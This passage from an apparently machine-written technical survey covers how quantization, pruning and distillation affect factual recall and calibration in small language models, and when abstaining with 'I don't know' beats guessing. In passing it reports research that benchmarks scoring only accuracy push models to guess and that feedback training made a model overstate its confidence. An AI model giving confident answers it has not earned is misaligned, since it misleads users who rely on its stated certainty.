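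Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found nearly the reverse in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They split PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, into thirds by the number of views of each subject's Wikipedia page, and applied 11 quantization and pruning methods at various strengths. The least popular third kept a larger share of its original accuracy than the most popular third in 104 of 105 combinations of model and setting. The differences were small with the three standard 4-bit methods and largest with pruning. The pattern held in 82 of 105 cases on a second set of questions.

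In absolute terms, the models still did best on popular subjects. They answered few questions about obscure subjects correctly before compression, and those few may have been unusually easy. Some PopQA questions ask for a person's occupation or country, which a model can guess without having stored the fact, and compression would not hurt such guesses much. Singh and colleagues also point out that models of this size held up well in their own test, so the two results don't conflict.

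Some recent models keep part of their knowledge in large lookup tables separate from their ordinary weights, and studies of these models do find greater losses for obscure subjects. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reduced the tables to about 1 bit per value and found that accuracy fell least on the quarter of PopQA questions about the most popular subjects. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) likewise reports more new errors on less popular subjects. Lookup tables may behave differently from ordinary weights, so this is only indirect evidence about most small models.

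There is little evidence that quantizing a model with several billion parameters to 4 bits removes long-tail facts in particular. The risk is greater for models with 1 or 2 billion parameters at 2 or 3 bits, which already lack most long-tail facts and lose more through rounding.

#### Confidence after quantization

Compression can change which questions a model answers correctly much more than it changes overall accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that even mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ, made models fail 22–35% of the PopQA questions they had previously answered correctly. Overall accuracy fell much less, so the models must also have started answering some other questions correctly. In many of these cases, the original model probably gave a right and a wrong answer nearly equal probability, so small rounding errors could change which one it chose.

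The models often stayed fairly confident on questions they got wrong only after compression. Under mild to moderate compression, their median confidence in these wrong answers was around 40–60%, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted the scores to match accuracy on a separate sample of questions. A model that abstained whenever its confidence fell below 50% would still give many of these answers.

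The problem seems worse for very small models. *Bits or permutations* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and measured their confidence from the probabilities they gave to the answer letters. At 8 bits, a model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 67% confidence and 49% accuracy. At 4 bits, its confidence was still 68%, but its accuracy fell to 35%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew less for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 24 to 28 points.

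A larger model shows similar damage. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 4-bit quantization raised the calibration error of Mistral-7B from 0.15 to 0.26 on a set of clinical texts. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to research reviewed in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), 4-bit GPTQ does the most harm on questions where the original model already had low confidence, but developers can correct much of the distortion afterwards.

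Quantization doesn't always leave models overconfident. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found slightly lower confidence in most 4-bit models, with drops of up to 13% on particular tasks. Developers therefore can't apply the same confidence correction to every quantized model.

The confidence threshold for answering is best set on the version of the model that users will run. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recommends this after finding that 4-bit quantization made Google's Gemma less certain and changed how often it answered. A threshold chosen for the 16-bit model could make the 4-bit one answer too often or too rarely.

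### Pruning

Pruning can remove individual weights, by setting them to zero, or larger parts such as neurons and whole layers. Removing whole parts makes the model smaller and faster on ordinary hardware, but severely damages it without further training. When Wu and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, its PopQA accuracy fell from 26% to 2%. Qwen and Gemma models of similar size still scored about 14% after the same pruning.

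Developers therefore usually retrain a pruned model, often with the original as its teacher. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report from the company Mistral, describes a family of models made this way. Mistral cut a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion parameters by narrowing its feed-forward layers, then trained the smaller model to match the original's predictions. It pruned the result to 8 billion parameters, this time also removing some whole layers, and retrained it. It then repeated the process to reach 3 billion.

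| Test | 24B original | 14B | 8B | 3B | 3B score as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 | 64% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 75% |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 87% |
| MBPP (programming) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 36.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 33.8 | 92% |
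| MATH (mathematics) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 | 108% |

The smallest model lost a quarter of its parent's TriviaQA score and over a third of its Natural Questions score, but did better than its parent at mathematics. That improvement can't be attributed to pruning, because each model also got more training along the way. The multiple-choice tests also make the losses look smaller than they are. If we count only the points above the 25% that random guessing scores on GPQA Diamond, the 3-billion-parameter model kept 74% of its parent's score, about the same as on TriviaQA. Guessing doesn't inflate scores this way on MATH and programming, where the contrast with recall remains.

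The pruned models recall about as much as other models of their size. On TriviaQA, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral scored 59%, between Qwen 3 4B at 53% and Gemma 3 4B at 64%. In mathematics it scored 60%, twice the Gemma model's score. This suggests that a pruned model's final size and training matter more for recall than how much its parent could recall.

Pruning a larger model reduces the training needed to produce a good small one. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares 4-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with ones pruned from Llama 3.1 8B. After 10 billion tokens of training, the pruned model scored 19.5 points higher on average. The tests mainly covered common sense, science and reading, so the result is weak evidence about how well pruned models retain obscure facts.

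Reasoning doesn't always survive compression better than factual recall does. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model with half its layers removed kept only 49% of its original score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even after distillation on about 94 billion tokens. It might have recovered further with the extra mathematics and code training that developers often add. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), pruned models did reasonably well on the school mathematics used to retrain them but often gave nonsensical answers on other tests.

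These losses might be easier to repair than lost facts. A model can practise arithmetic on almost any mathematics text, but it will relearn a museum's opening year only if that year appears in the retraining data, probably many times. So retraining on ordinary text won't restore many long-tail facts, even if the model has room for them.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns either from text the teacher generates or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information. For instance, they can show that the teacher assigned a probability near 1 to the year 1974 and a small probability to 1973.

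A good teacher model doesn't increase the student model's storage capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model could hold 48 billion bits of facts, and the 3-billion-parameter model derived from it could hold 6 billion. The teacher can present facts more clearly and repeat them more often, helping the student use its capacity better, but if the teacher were full, seven-eighths of its facts still wouldn't fit. Mistral found that a stronger teacher didn't produce a better student in the main phase of training, though it did help in the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions.

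Distilled models can copy their teacher's reasoning much more successfully than its factual knowledge. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, with smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on its outputs. They tested mathematics with AIME, an American competition, and recall with MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The models had to answer without documents.

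| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MuSiQue, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 73.3% | 17.0% |
| Distilled Llama | 70B | 65.6% | 13.3% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32B | 64.4% | 2.7% |
| Distilled Llama | 8B | 42.2% | 0.0% |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept 88% of the teacher's mathematics score but only 16% of its recall score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights affects knowledge more than reasoning, and advise against distillation and pruning for tasks that depend on stored facts.

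These results call for caution because the students began as ordinary Llama and Qwen models, so their recall reflects what they learned from Meta's and Alibaba's training as well as what DeepSeek added. Questions that need several facts are also hard for a model that has stored only some of them. Pruning had the opposite effect in the same study. When Zhang and colleagues deleted half the weights of the 70-billion-parameter student without retraining it, its AIME score fell by almost two-thirds and its MuSiQue score by half.

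### Large and quantized, or small and precise?

A phone with 4 gigabytes free for a model can fit 2 billion parameters at 16 bits, 4 billion at 8 bits or 8 billion at 4 bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, these models could hold 4, 8 and 5.6 billion bits of facts respectively, so the 8-bit model could hold the most, and the 4-bit model could still hold more than the 16-bit one.

Tests of released models make 4 bits look better than that. On Li's obscure questions, doubling the parameters raises scores by about 5 percentage points. Quantizing to 4 bits with the same two methods lowered the scores of Wang and colleagues' models by 2.5 to 5.8 points. So a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits may recall facts about as well as one with 4 billion at 8 bits, although this estimate is rough and the two studies used different questions.

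The results of Zhang and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues allow more direct comparisons. The memory figures below are the number of parameters multiplied by the bits per weight, excluding overheads.

| Test | Model | Bits per weight | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 1.58 | 133 GB | 14.0% |
| MuSiQue | Distilled Llama, 70B | 16 | 140 GB | 13.3% |
| MuSiQue | Distilled Llama, 70B | 4 | 35 GB | 10.3–12.0% |
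| MuSiQue | Distilled Qwen, 32B | 16 | 64 GB | 2.7% |
| Rare words | Qwen2.5, 7.6B | 2.6 | 2.5 GB | 87% |
| Rare words | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 16 | 3.0 GB | 87% |
| Rare words | Llama 3.2, 3.2B | 2.6 | 1.0 GB | 77% |
| Rare words | Llama 3.2, 1.2B | 16 | 2.4 GB | 82% |

A larger model at 4 bits is usually a better choice than a smaller one at 16 bits. The 70-billion-parameter Llama recalled far more than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen in about half the memory, though differences between the two families may explain some of that gap. Singh and colleagues' results support this within one family. Llama 3.2 3B defined 89% of the rare words at 16 bits and lost no significant number at 4 bits, where it needs less memory than the 1-billion-parameter version at 16 bits.

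Below 3 bits, the advantage mostly disappears. DeepSeek-R1 at 1.58 bits did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from it, using nearly the same amount of memory, and the two Qwen2.5 models tied. The Llama with 3.2 billion parameters defined fewer words than the smaller Llama, but used less than half the memory.

Apple's on-device model, with 3 billion parameters at 2 bits each, is in this low range. It can't store 2 bits of facts per parameter, because that would use all its memory and leave none for language. If its developers applied the rounding during training, it may have lost less than models quantized afterwards. Either way, such a model can store fewer facts than one would expect from its parameter count.

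### How a teacher can make a student guess

A student may learn from its teacher to state facts that it hasn't stored. Suppose the teacher writes "The museum opened in 1974" and thousands of similar sentences about other museums. The student can easily learn that a year follows "opened in". If it has no room for the individual years, the best it can do is spread its probability over the plausible ones. When someone asks about a museum, it will begin the same confident sentence and then have to pick a year.

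The knowledge-mismatch hypothesis applies especially to fine-tuning, the shorter training that teaches a pretrained model how to respond. If an example gives an answer the model has already stored, the model learns to recall it. If the answer is new, the model may instead learn to answer such questions whether or not it knows the answer.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), an early test, varied the share of new facts in the fine-tuning examples. The model learned new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned the new facts, its tendency to give wrong answers rose in proportion. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm, because by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

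Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested what happens when a small model learns from a larger one. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's original LLaMA and questions from TriviaQA. Each model first answered the training questions, and Wee and Baghdadi kept its right answers and replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on its own answers and another copy on the larger model's answers, which included facts that the small model had probably not stored.

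They tested both copies on 17,524 new questions after each of five rounds of training. The table shows averages over the five rounds.

| | Trained on its own replies | Trained on the larger model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 7,043 | 7,830 |
| Wrong answers | 704 | 1,491 |
| "I don't know" | 9,777 | 8,202 |
| Attempt rate | 44% | 53% |
| Selective accuracy | 91% | 84% |
| Hallucination rate | 7% | 15% |

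The copy trained on the larger model's replies gave more than twice as many wrong answers as the other copy, but also 11% more right ones, so the mismatch wasn't purely harmful. It attempted about 1,574 more questions and gave 787 more right answers and 787 more wrong ones.

Wee and Baghdadi take this result to confirm the hypothesis, but it could have another explanation. The larger model knew more, so its set contained fewer "I don't know" replies, and a model trained on fewer of them may simply abstain less on every kind of question. Separating the two effects would require two training sets with equal numbers of "I don't know" replies, only one of them matched to the small model's knowledge. The experiment also covers only one pair of models from 2023 and one set of questions.

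Even so, it shows that the same small model can guess more or less often depending on whose answers it is trained to copy. That supports the claim that small models need different training examples from large ones. It doesn't show that the more cautious copy was better, since the other copy's extra attempts added as many right answers as wrong ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it would be good in a pub quiz but bad for drug doses.

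## When is "I don't know" the better answer, and does model size change the rule?

A simple scoring scheme shows when a guess is worth the risk. A model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and it loses L points for a wrong answer. The penalty L grows with the harm that an error does.

Suppose the model's best guess has a probability p of being right. If the model answers, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is p − L(1 − p). Abstaining scores 0. Answering is therefore better when

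p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p > L/(1 + L)

The fraction on the right is the confidence threshold. With no penalty it is 0, so any guess beats abstaining. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (OpenAI's 2025 preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which is a misprint. By its own formula, the penalty is 3.)

The formula does not include the number of parameters. A small model has a lower p because it has stored fewer of the answers, but L depends on what the user does with the answer. A wrong opening year wastes as much of a museum visitor's time whichever model supplied it. A higher penalty might be appropriate for a small model that mostly serves people who are offline and can't check its answers, but it would also be appropriate for a large model serving the same people.

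### Two models, one threshold

Suppose the penalty is 3, so the threshold is 75%, and we ask a large and a small model the same 100 questions. For each model, the questions fall into three groups. Its best guess has a 90% chance of being right in the strong group, 60% in the middling group and 10% in the weak group.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong questions (90%) | 60 | 20 |
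| Middling questions (60%) | 20 | 20 |
| Weak questions (10%) | 20 | 60 |
| Attempt rate | 60% | 20% |
| Right and wrong answers | 54 and 6 | 18 and 2 |
| Selective accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Score | 36 | 12 |
| Score if it answers everything | −28 | −156 |

The small model abstains twice as often as the large one under the same rule. If either model also answered its middling questions, it would get 12 right and 8 wrong, and its score would fall by 12 points.

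The two models have equal selective accuracy here only because a single group of questions clears the threshold. With a penalty of 1, both models should answer their middling questions too. The large model then gets 66 of 80 right (83%) and the small one 30 of 40 (75%). Making the small model more cautious by raising its threshold above 60% would cut its score from 20 to 16, so lower selective accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model's threshold is too low.

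### When a model can't tell which questions it knows

So far, each model's confidence has matched its exact chance of being right on each question. Suppose instead that the small model cannot distinguish the questions it is likely to get right from the others. It can then do no better than give every answer 36% confidence, because 36 of its 100 best guesses are right. It is still calibrated, but it should abstain on everything whenever the penalty is above about 0.56, so with a penalty of 3 it scores 0 instead of 12. A large model with the same problem would give every answer 68% confidence, and should answer everything until the penalty passes about 2.1.

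With a penalty of 1, the large model should answer every question and the small one none. Abstaining is the right choice for the small model given its current ability to distinguish questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. Improving that ability could raise its score from 0 to 20.

Being partly able to tell strong questions from the others also helps a small model less. If each model has an internal signal that comes on for 90% of its strong questions and, by mistake, for 10% of the others, the large model's signal comes on for 58 questions, and its best guess is right on 50 of them, or 86%. The small model's signal comes on for 26 questions, and its best guess is right on 18, or 69%. With a threshold of 75%, the large model should answer when the signal comes on, and the small one still shouldn't answer at all.

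The signal is equally good in both models, but the small one has 80 questions that can trigger a false alarm, compared with 40 for the large one, and fewer strong questions to outweigh them. The same problem arises in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false even with a good test. A small model therefore needs better discrimination than a large one to be of any use under a strict threshold. This is a reason to give small models more or better abstention training, but not to change the threshold.

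### When abstaining leads to help

An abstention is worth more than 0 if the user then gets the answer some other way. Call its value r. The model should now answer only when p − L(1 − p) > r, so the threshold becomes

(L + r)/(1 + L)

Suppose a museum app searches the web whenever its model abstains, and the search leads to a right answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the search is worth r = 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8 points. The confidence threshold for answering rises to 95%, and the small model should abstain even on its strong questions. If we deduct 0.3 points for the user's wait, r falls to 0.5 and the threshold to 87.5%, and the model should answer its strong questions.

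The value r can also be negative. It might be −1 if an offline user has to decide at once and "I don't know" only wastes time. The threshold then drops to 50%, and the middling questions become worth answering.

Small models may well have more help available than large ones, since they can pass a question to a larger model. That justifies a higher confidence threshold for answering, but only while the larger model is reachable. A model running on a phone should answer more freely in a tunnel with no signal than on a good connection, so no single level of caution trained into it will suit both situations.

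### Why pretraining leads to wrong answers

Models often guess even when abstaining would be the better choice. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) offers a two-part explanation, based on how models first learn from text and how developers test them. The paper is the *Nature* version of the 2025 preprint, with an experiment added. Co-author Santosh Vempala described the preprint in a talk as "entirely theoretical".

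The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare generating text to a sorting task. Imagine a pile of responses, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random errors. Any language model can sort this pile, if one accepts each response to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

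The error rate on the left is how often the model generates an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays missing from the training text, a model can sort valid responses from erroneous ones no better than chance. Its sorting error rate is then about one half, and nearly every birthday it generates will be wrong.

The bound matters only if δ is small. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and the share of real text those responses make up. A model with such a gap could predict text better by scaling all those probabilities up or down together. Pretraining rewards better prediction, so it tends to close the gap. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly.

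Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues construct an ideal model that has memorized every fact in its training data. On a question it has never seen, this model abstains exactly as often as the training text does for such questions, and otherwise guesses at random. It has learned how often people admit ignorance, which is unrelated to how much the model itself knows.

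#### Facts that appear once

To estimate how many errors to expect, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many of the species in a naturalist's net turn up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. In the same way, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it. For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

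error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that state a fact found in no other example, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of examples. For birthdays, m is 364. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the subtracted terms total about 1 percentage point. So if 20% of the examples contain birthdays that appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 19% of birthdays wrong.

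The ideal model makes errors only on facts it never saw. The facts it saw once are used only to estimate how many unseen facts there are, not because the model gets them wrong. In practice, a model may also fail to learn a fact from a single mention, which would add errors.

The bound applies to models of any size trained on those examples, so it gives no reason to treat small models differently. It covers only pretrained models that are calibrated in this weak sense. OpenAI's preprint gives the example of a database of answers combined with a calculator, which would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues assume that training text contains no errors and that test questions resemble it. They expect more errors when those assumptions fail.

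### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. This amounts to a penalty of 0 for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess then always has a better expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. They think "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points there, and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

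Such scoring may give developers who pick models by accuracy more reason to encourage guessing in small models than in large ones. If the large model in the table never abstained, its accuracy would rise from 54% to 68%, with 14 more right answers and 26 more wrong ones per 100 questions. The small model's accuracy would double from 18% to 36%, with 18 more right answers and 62 more wrong ones. The small model would gain more accuracy even though a smaller share of its guesses would be right.

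#### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing errors is an old idea, and several school exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should include the scoring rule for errors and abstentions, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. In most of their tests, they offered credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. A credit of 0.75 with no penalty (r = 0.75 and L = 0 in the formula) gives the same threshold as a penalty of 3 with no credit.

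They tried this on four leading models of early 2026, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. The table gives scores without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score with penalty of 1, scoring not stated | Score with penalty of 1, scoring stated |
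|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But with a penalty of 1, it raises all four scores. Telling the models how they are scored helps even without the check, and Grok 4 gains slightly more from this (0.20 points) than from the check alone (0.19).

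The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered without the check, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Large models can therefore also be badly overconfident under a strict threshold, and the remedy is the same at any size.

Kalai and colleagues also report that, with open rubrics, the check helps even when there is no penalty. That result is weaker than it sounds, because a model with no reason to abstain can't use the check as designed. They instead tested a different technique, in which each model picked the better of its two answers, and they didn't adjust for the extra computation. In a smaller test of two OpenAI models of undisclosed size, GPT-5-mini, which often abstains by default, was less accurate than o4-mini. When the prompt told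 both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

The experiment shows that one useful technique would look worse if models were judged by accuracy, but not that accuracy scores are the reason today's models guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although its default accuracy was lower than the older model's, so developers do sometimes accept lower accuracy. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. They also note that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

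### Is it easier for a small model to know its limits?

In its post about the preprint, OpenAI rejects the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucinations. Its example is the question in Māori, which a model that knows none of the language can easily decline to answer. OpenAI adds, citing the preprint, that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

The Māori example is an illustration that appears in neither the preprint nor the *Nature* paper, and OpenAI reports no test of it. Two extreme cases in OpenAI's preprint give some mathematical support to the claim about computation. In the first, a model knows nothing about language and gives every possible response the same probability. Its δ is 0, so it is calibrated in the weak sense, although its output is mostly errors.

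In the second case, someone asks a model to decrypt a message whose cipher is too strong for any efficient program to break. If the model picks one of the possible messages at random and gives each the same tiny probability, it is again calibrated but almost always wrong. Calibration takes almost no computation here, but no practical amount would make the model accurate.

These cases prove that weak calibration can require little computation, but they don't prove the same of finding out which questions to answer. The random decrypter is like the small model that gave all 100 questions a confidence of 36%, which was calibrated but didn't help it choose between them. The preprint similarly notes that on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a hard test that also measures calibration, a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence gets a perfect calibration score.

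The Māori speaker's question and the encrypted message are also recognizable by their form, so a model can learn to abstain on anything written in Māori or in code. But a question about a museum's opening year looks the same whether or not the model has stored the year. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma in Calderon and colleagues' tests had stored only 15% of the Wikipedia facts, and it would have to tell those from the rest. On most subjects, a small model is like the model that knows a little Māori, because it can answer some questions and has to work out which ones.

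OpenAI's argument does hold for a model that knows almost nothing about a subject. In the two-model example, the small model could make the right choice on 80 of 100 questions by abstaining on all of them, while the large one would be right on only 60 if it answered everything. But a model that knew 95 of the 100 answers could also do well without any self-knowledge, by always answering. Choosing is hardest for models in between, and a model that chooses correctly by never answering is of little use on that subject. Only measurements can show whether real models get better or worse at telling what they know from what they don't as they grow.

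### What limited memory does to confidence

The singleton theorem doesn't account for how much a model can store, which is the main difference between small and large models. Kalai and colleagues separately analyze models that are too weak for a task. Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of", so it can't choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind" and must get at least half of such cases wrong. They suggest that a poor model could also explain why language models invent references to published works, even though such works are usually mentioned many times.

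*The Cost of Compression* works out the effect of limited storage directly. It considers N questions with K equally likely answers each. A model sees the answers to M of them, has B bits to store them in, and must answer every question. Its error rate is then at least

(M/N) × d + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second term is the error from guessing on facts the model never saw, much as in the singleton theorem. In the first term, d is the lowest possible error rate on facts the model did see, given B/M bits for each. Storing a fact with ten possible answers takes 3.3 bits. A model with 3.3 bits per fact can have a d of 0, while a model with half that has a d of at least 26%. If both models saw 60 of 100 answers, the first gets at least 36% of all questions wrong and the second at least 52%, and the difference comes entirely from the first term.

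The paper's tests on real models support the same conclusion. The tests used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on invented facts with small sets of added weights that controlled how much it could learn. As the number of facts grew, the model made more errors on facts it had seen in training, and adding more weights changed the number of facts at which this happened.

How a model uses scarce memory also affects how well it can abstain. A model with half the bits it needs could store half the facts exactly and guess the rest, which gives 55% accuracy. The most efficient code instead stores a blurred version of every fact and gets 74% right, so it does better on a test that counts only accuracy. But with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the model with exact facts can answer half the questions with certainty and abstain on the others, while the model with blurred facts should answer none, because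 its 74% chance on each question is just below the 75% threshold. Training only for accuracy might therefore make a small model less able to separate the questions it should answer from those it should not.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, raise a related objection to treating abstention as the cure. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors to guessing about facts the model never saw, on which it could in principle abstain. Guo and Li rule out that source of error by assuming the model has seen every true fact, without mistakes, and treats everything else as false. They then ask how well a model with limited memory can tell true statements from false ones.

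Guo and Li compare the model to a Bloom filter, a data structure that checks whether an item is on a list and saves memory by sometimes accepting items that aren't. They prove how many bits per fact any such checker needs when true statements are rare among the plausible ones. If it must accept all the true statements and may accept a share ε of the false ones, it needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, so each extra bit per fact halves the false acceptances. Suppose a museum has 500 plausible opening years, 499 of them false. With 4 bits per fact, the checker would accept about 31 false years along with the true one; with 9 bits, it would accept about one false year.

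The result also describes the best use of limited memory for a model that estimates the probability of each statement and is scored on those probabilities in the standard way. Such a model should be confident about all the facts and give each false statement either no confidence or the same confidence as a fact. The false statements in the second group are its errors, and no confidence threshold can separate them from the facts. Guo and Li found this tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in larger pretrained models they fine-tuned on made-up ID numbers and on real ISBNs (book identification numbers).

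The objection doesn't refute the threshold rule, which needs only the actual chance of being right. Nor does it show that hallucination is unavoidable, since a model can reject more statements, though it will then reject more true ones too. Guo and Li prove that adjusting the threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other, and that improving that tradeoff requires more memory per fact or an outside source such as retrieval. Their proof covers random facts and true-or-false judgements, which are simpler than open questions. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), a review of this literature, describes the theories based on calibration, test incentives and memory as complementary.

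The memory theories imply that a small model, with fewer bits for each fact, has to accept more false statements or reject more true ones, even with ideal training. Training could still move a particular small model closer to that limit. Guo and Li's analysis supports extra fine-tuning on the most important facts, because this training leads the model to use more of its memory for them.

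## Can small models tell what they do not know?

In 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that larger models were better at judging their own knowledge. According to *AbstentionBench*, a model given the right prompt could estimate the probability that its answer was correct, and these estimates became better calibrated as models grew. However, according to *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024), the models judged themselves well on most questions but not on long-tail facts or on material unlike their training data. Small models need self-knowledge most on long-tail facts, so the 2022 result left open whether they can tell what they do not know. Later studies have mostly found that size has a weaker effect or none, but many of them measure something other than whether a model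 can recognize its own missing facts.

### Reading a model's confidence

One way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to multiply the probabilities it gives to each token. Longer answers then score lower, and if an answer can be worded in several ways, its probability is split among them. Researchers can avoid this by asking the model whether the proposed answer is correct and using the probability it gives to "yes", a measure called P(True). *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked four times which US state produces the most peaches. It answered California, which is correct, three times and Georgia once. It gave "yes" a probability of 98–99% for the California answers and 42% for Georgia.

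Agreement between repeated answers can also be used to estimate a model's confidence, because a model that hasn't stored a museum's opening year will tend to give a different year each time. Asking the model how sure it is takes the least computation, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these stated confidences are mostly too high. It also reports that training on human feedback made the answer probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 less well calibrated, possibly because the reward models give higher scores to confident replies.

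Developers with access to a model's internals can also train a classifier, or probe, on its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a question. To do this, they need a set of questions for which they already know whether the model answers correctly.

How well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones can depend a great deal on how that confidence is measured. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 100 TriviaQA questions, using two models from different families. Each method was scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Stated confidence scored 0.96 and 0.94 for the two models, while agreement with three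 further answers scored 0.77 and 0.79.

Agreement did worse partly because models can repeat a mistake. In six of the two models' 17 errors, all the extra answers repeated the error. Stated confidence depended partly on wording. When Meyer and colleagues asked for it again in equivalent words, the confidence for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, and other studies have found stated confidence much less useful.

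### Does discrimination improve with size?

Kapikiran and colleagues compared five models on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), academic subjects (MMLU) and medicine (MedMCQA). They tried nine ways of scoring confidence and reported the best one for each model and test, which slightly inflates every model's results. The table instead uses one of their methods throughout and averages the results over the three tests. In this method, each model writes four answers and picks the best, and its confidence is the probability that this answer is right minus the probability that none of the four is.

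| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | undisclosed | 60% | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 57% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 48% | 0.66 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | about 4B in use at a time | 38% | 0.70 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3B | 30% | 0.67 |

Accuracy halves from the top of the table to the bottom, but discrimination doesn't fall. The smallest model did do worse on TruthfulQA, where its best method scored 0.62, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for the other models' best methods. That test is built around popular false beliefs, and a model's confidence in those may be as high as its confidence in true statements.

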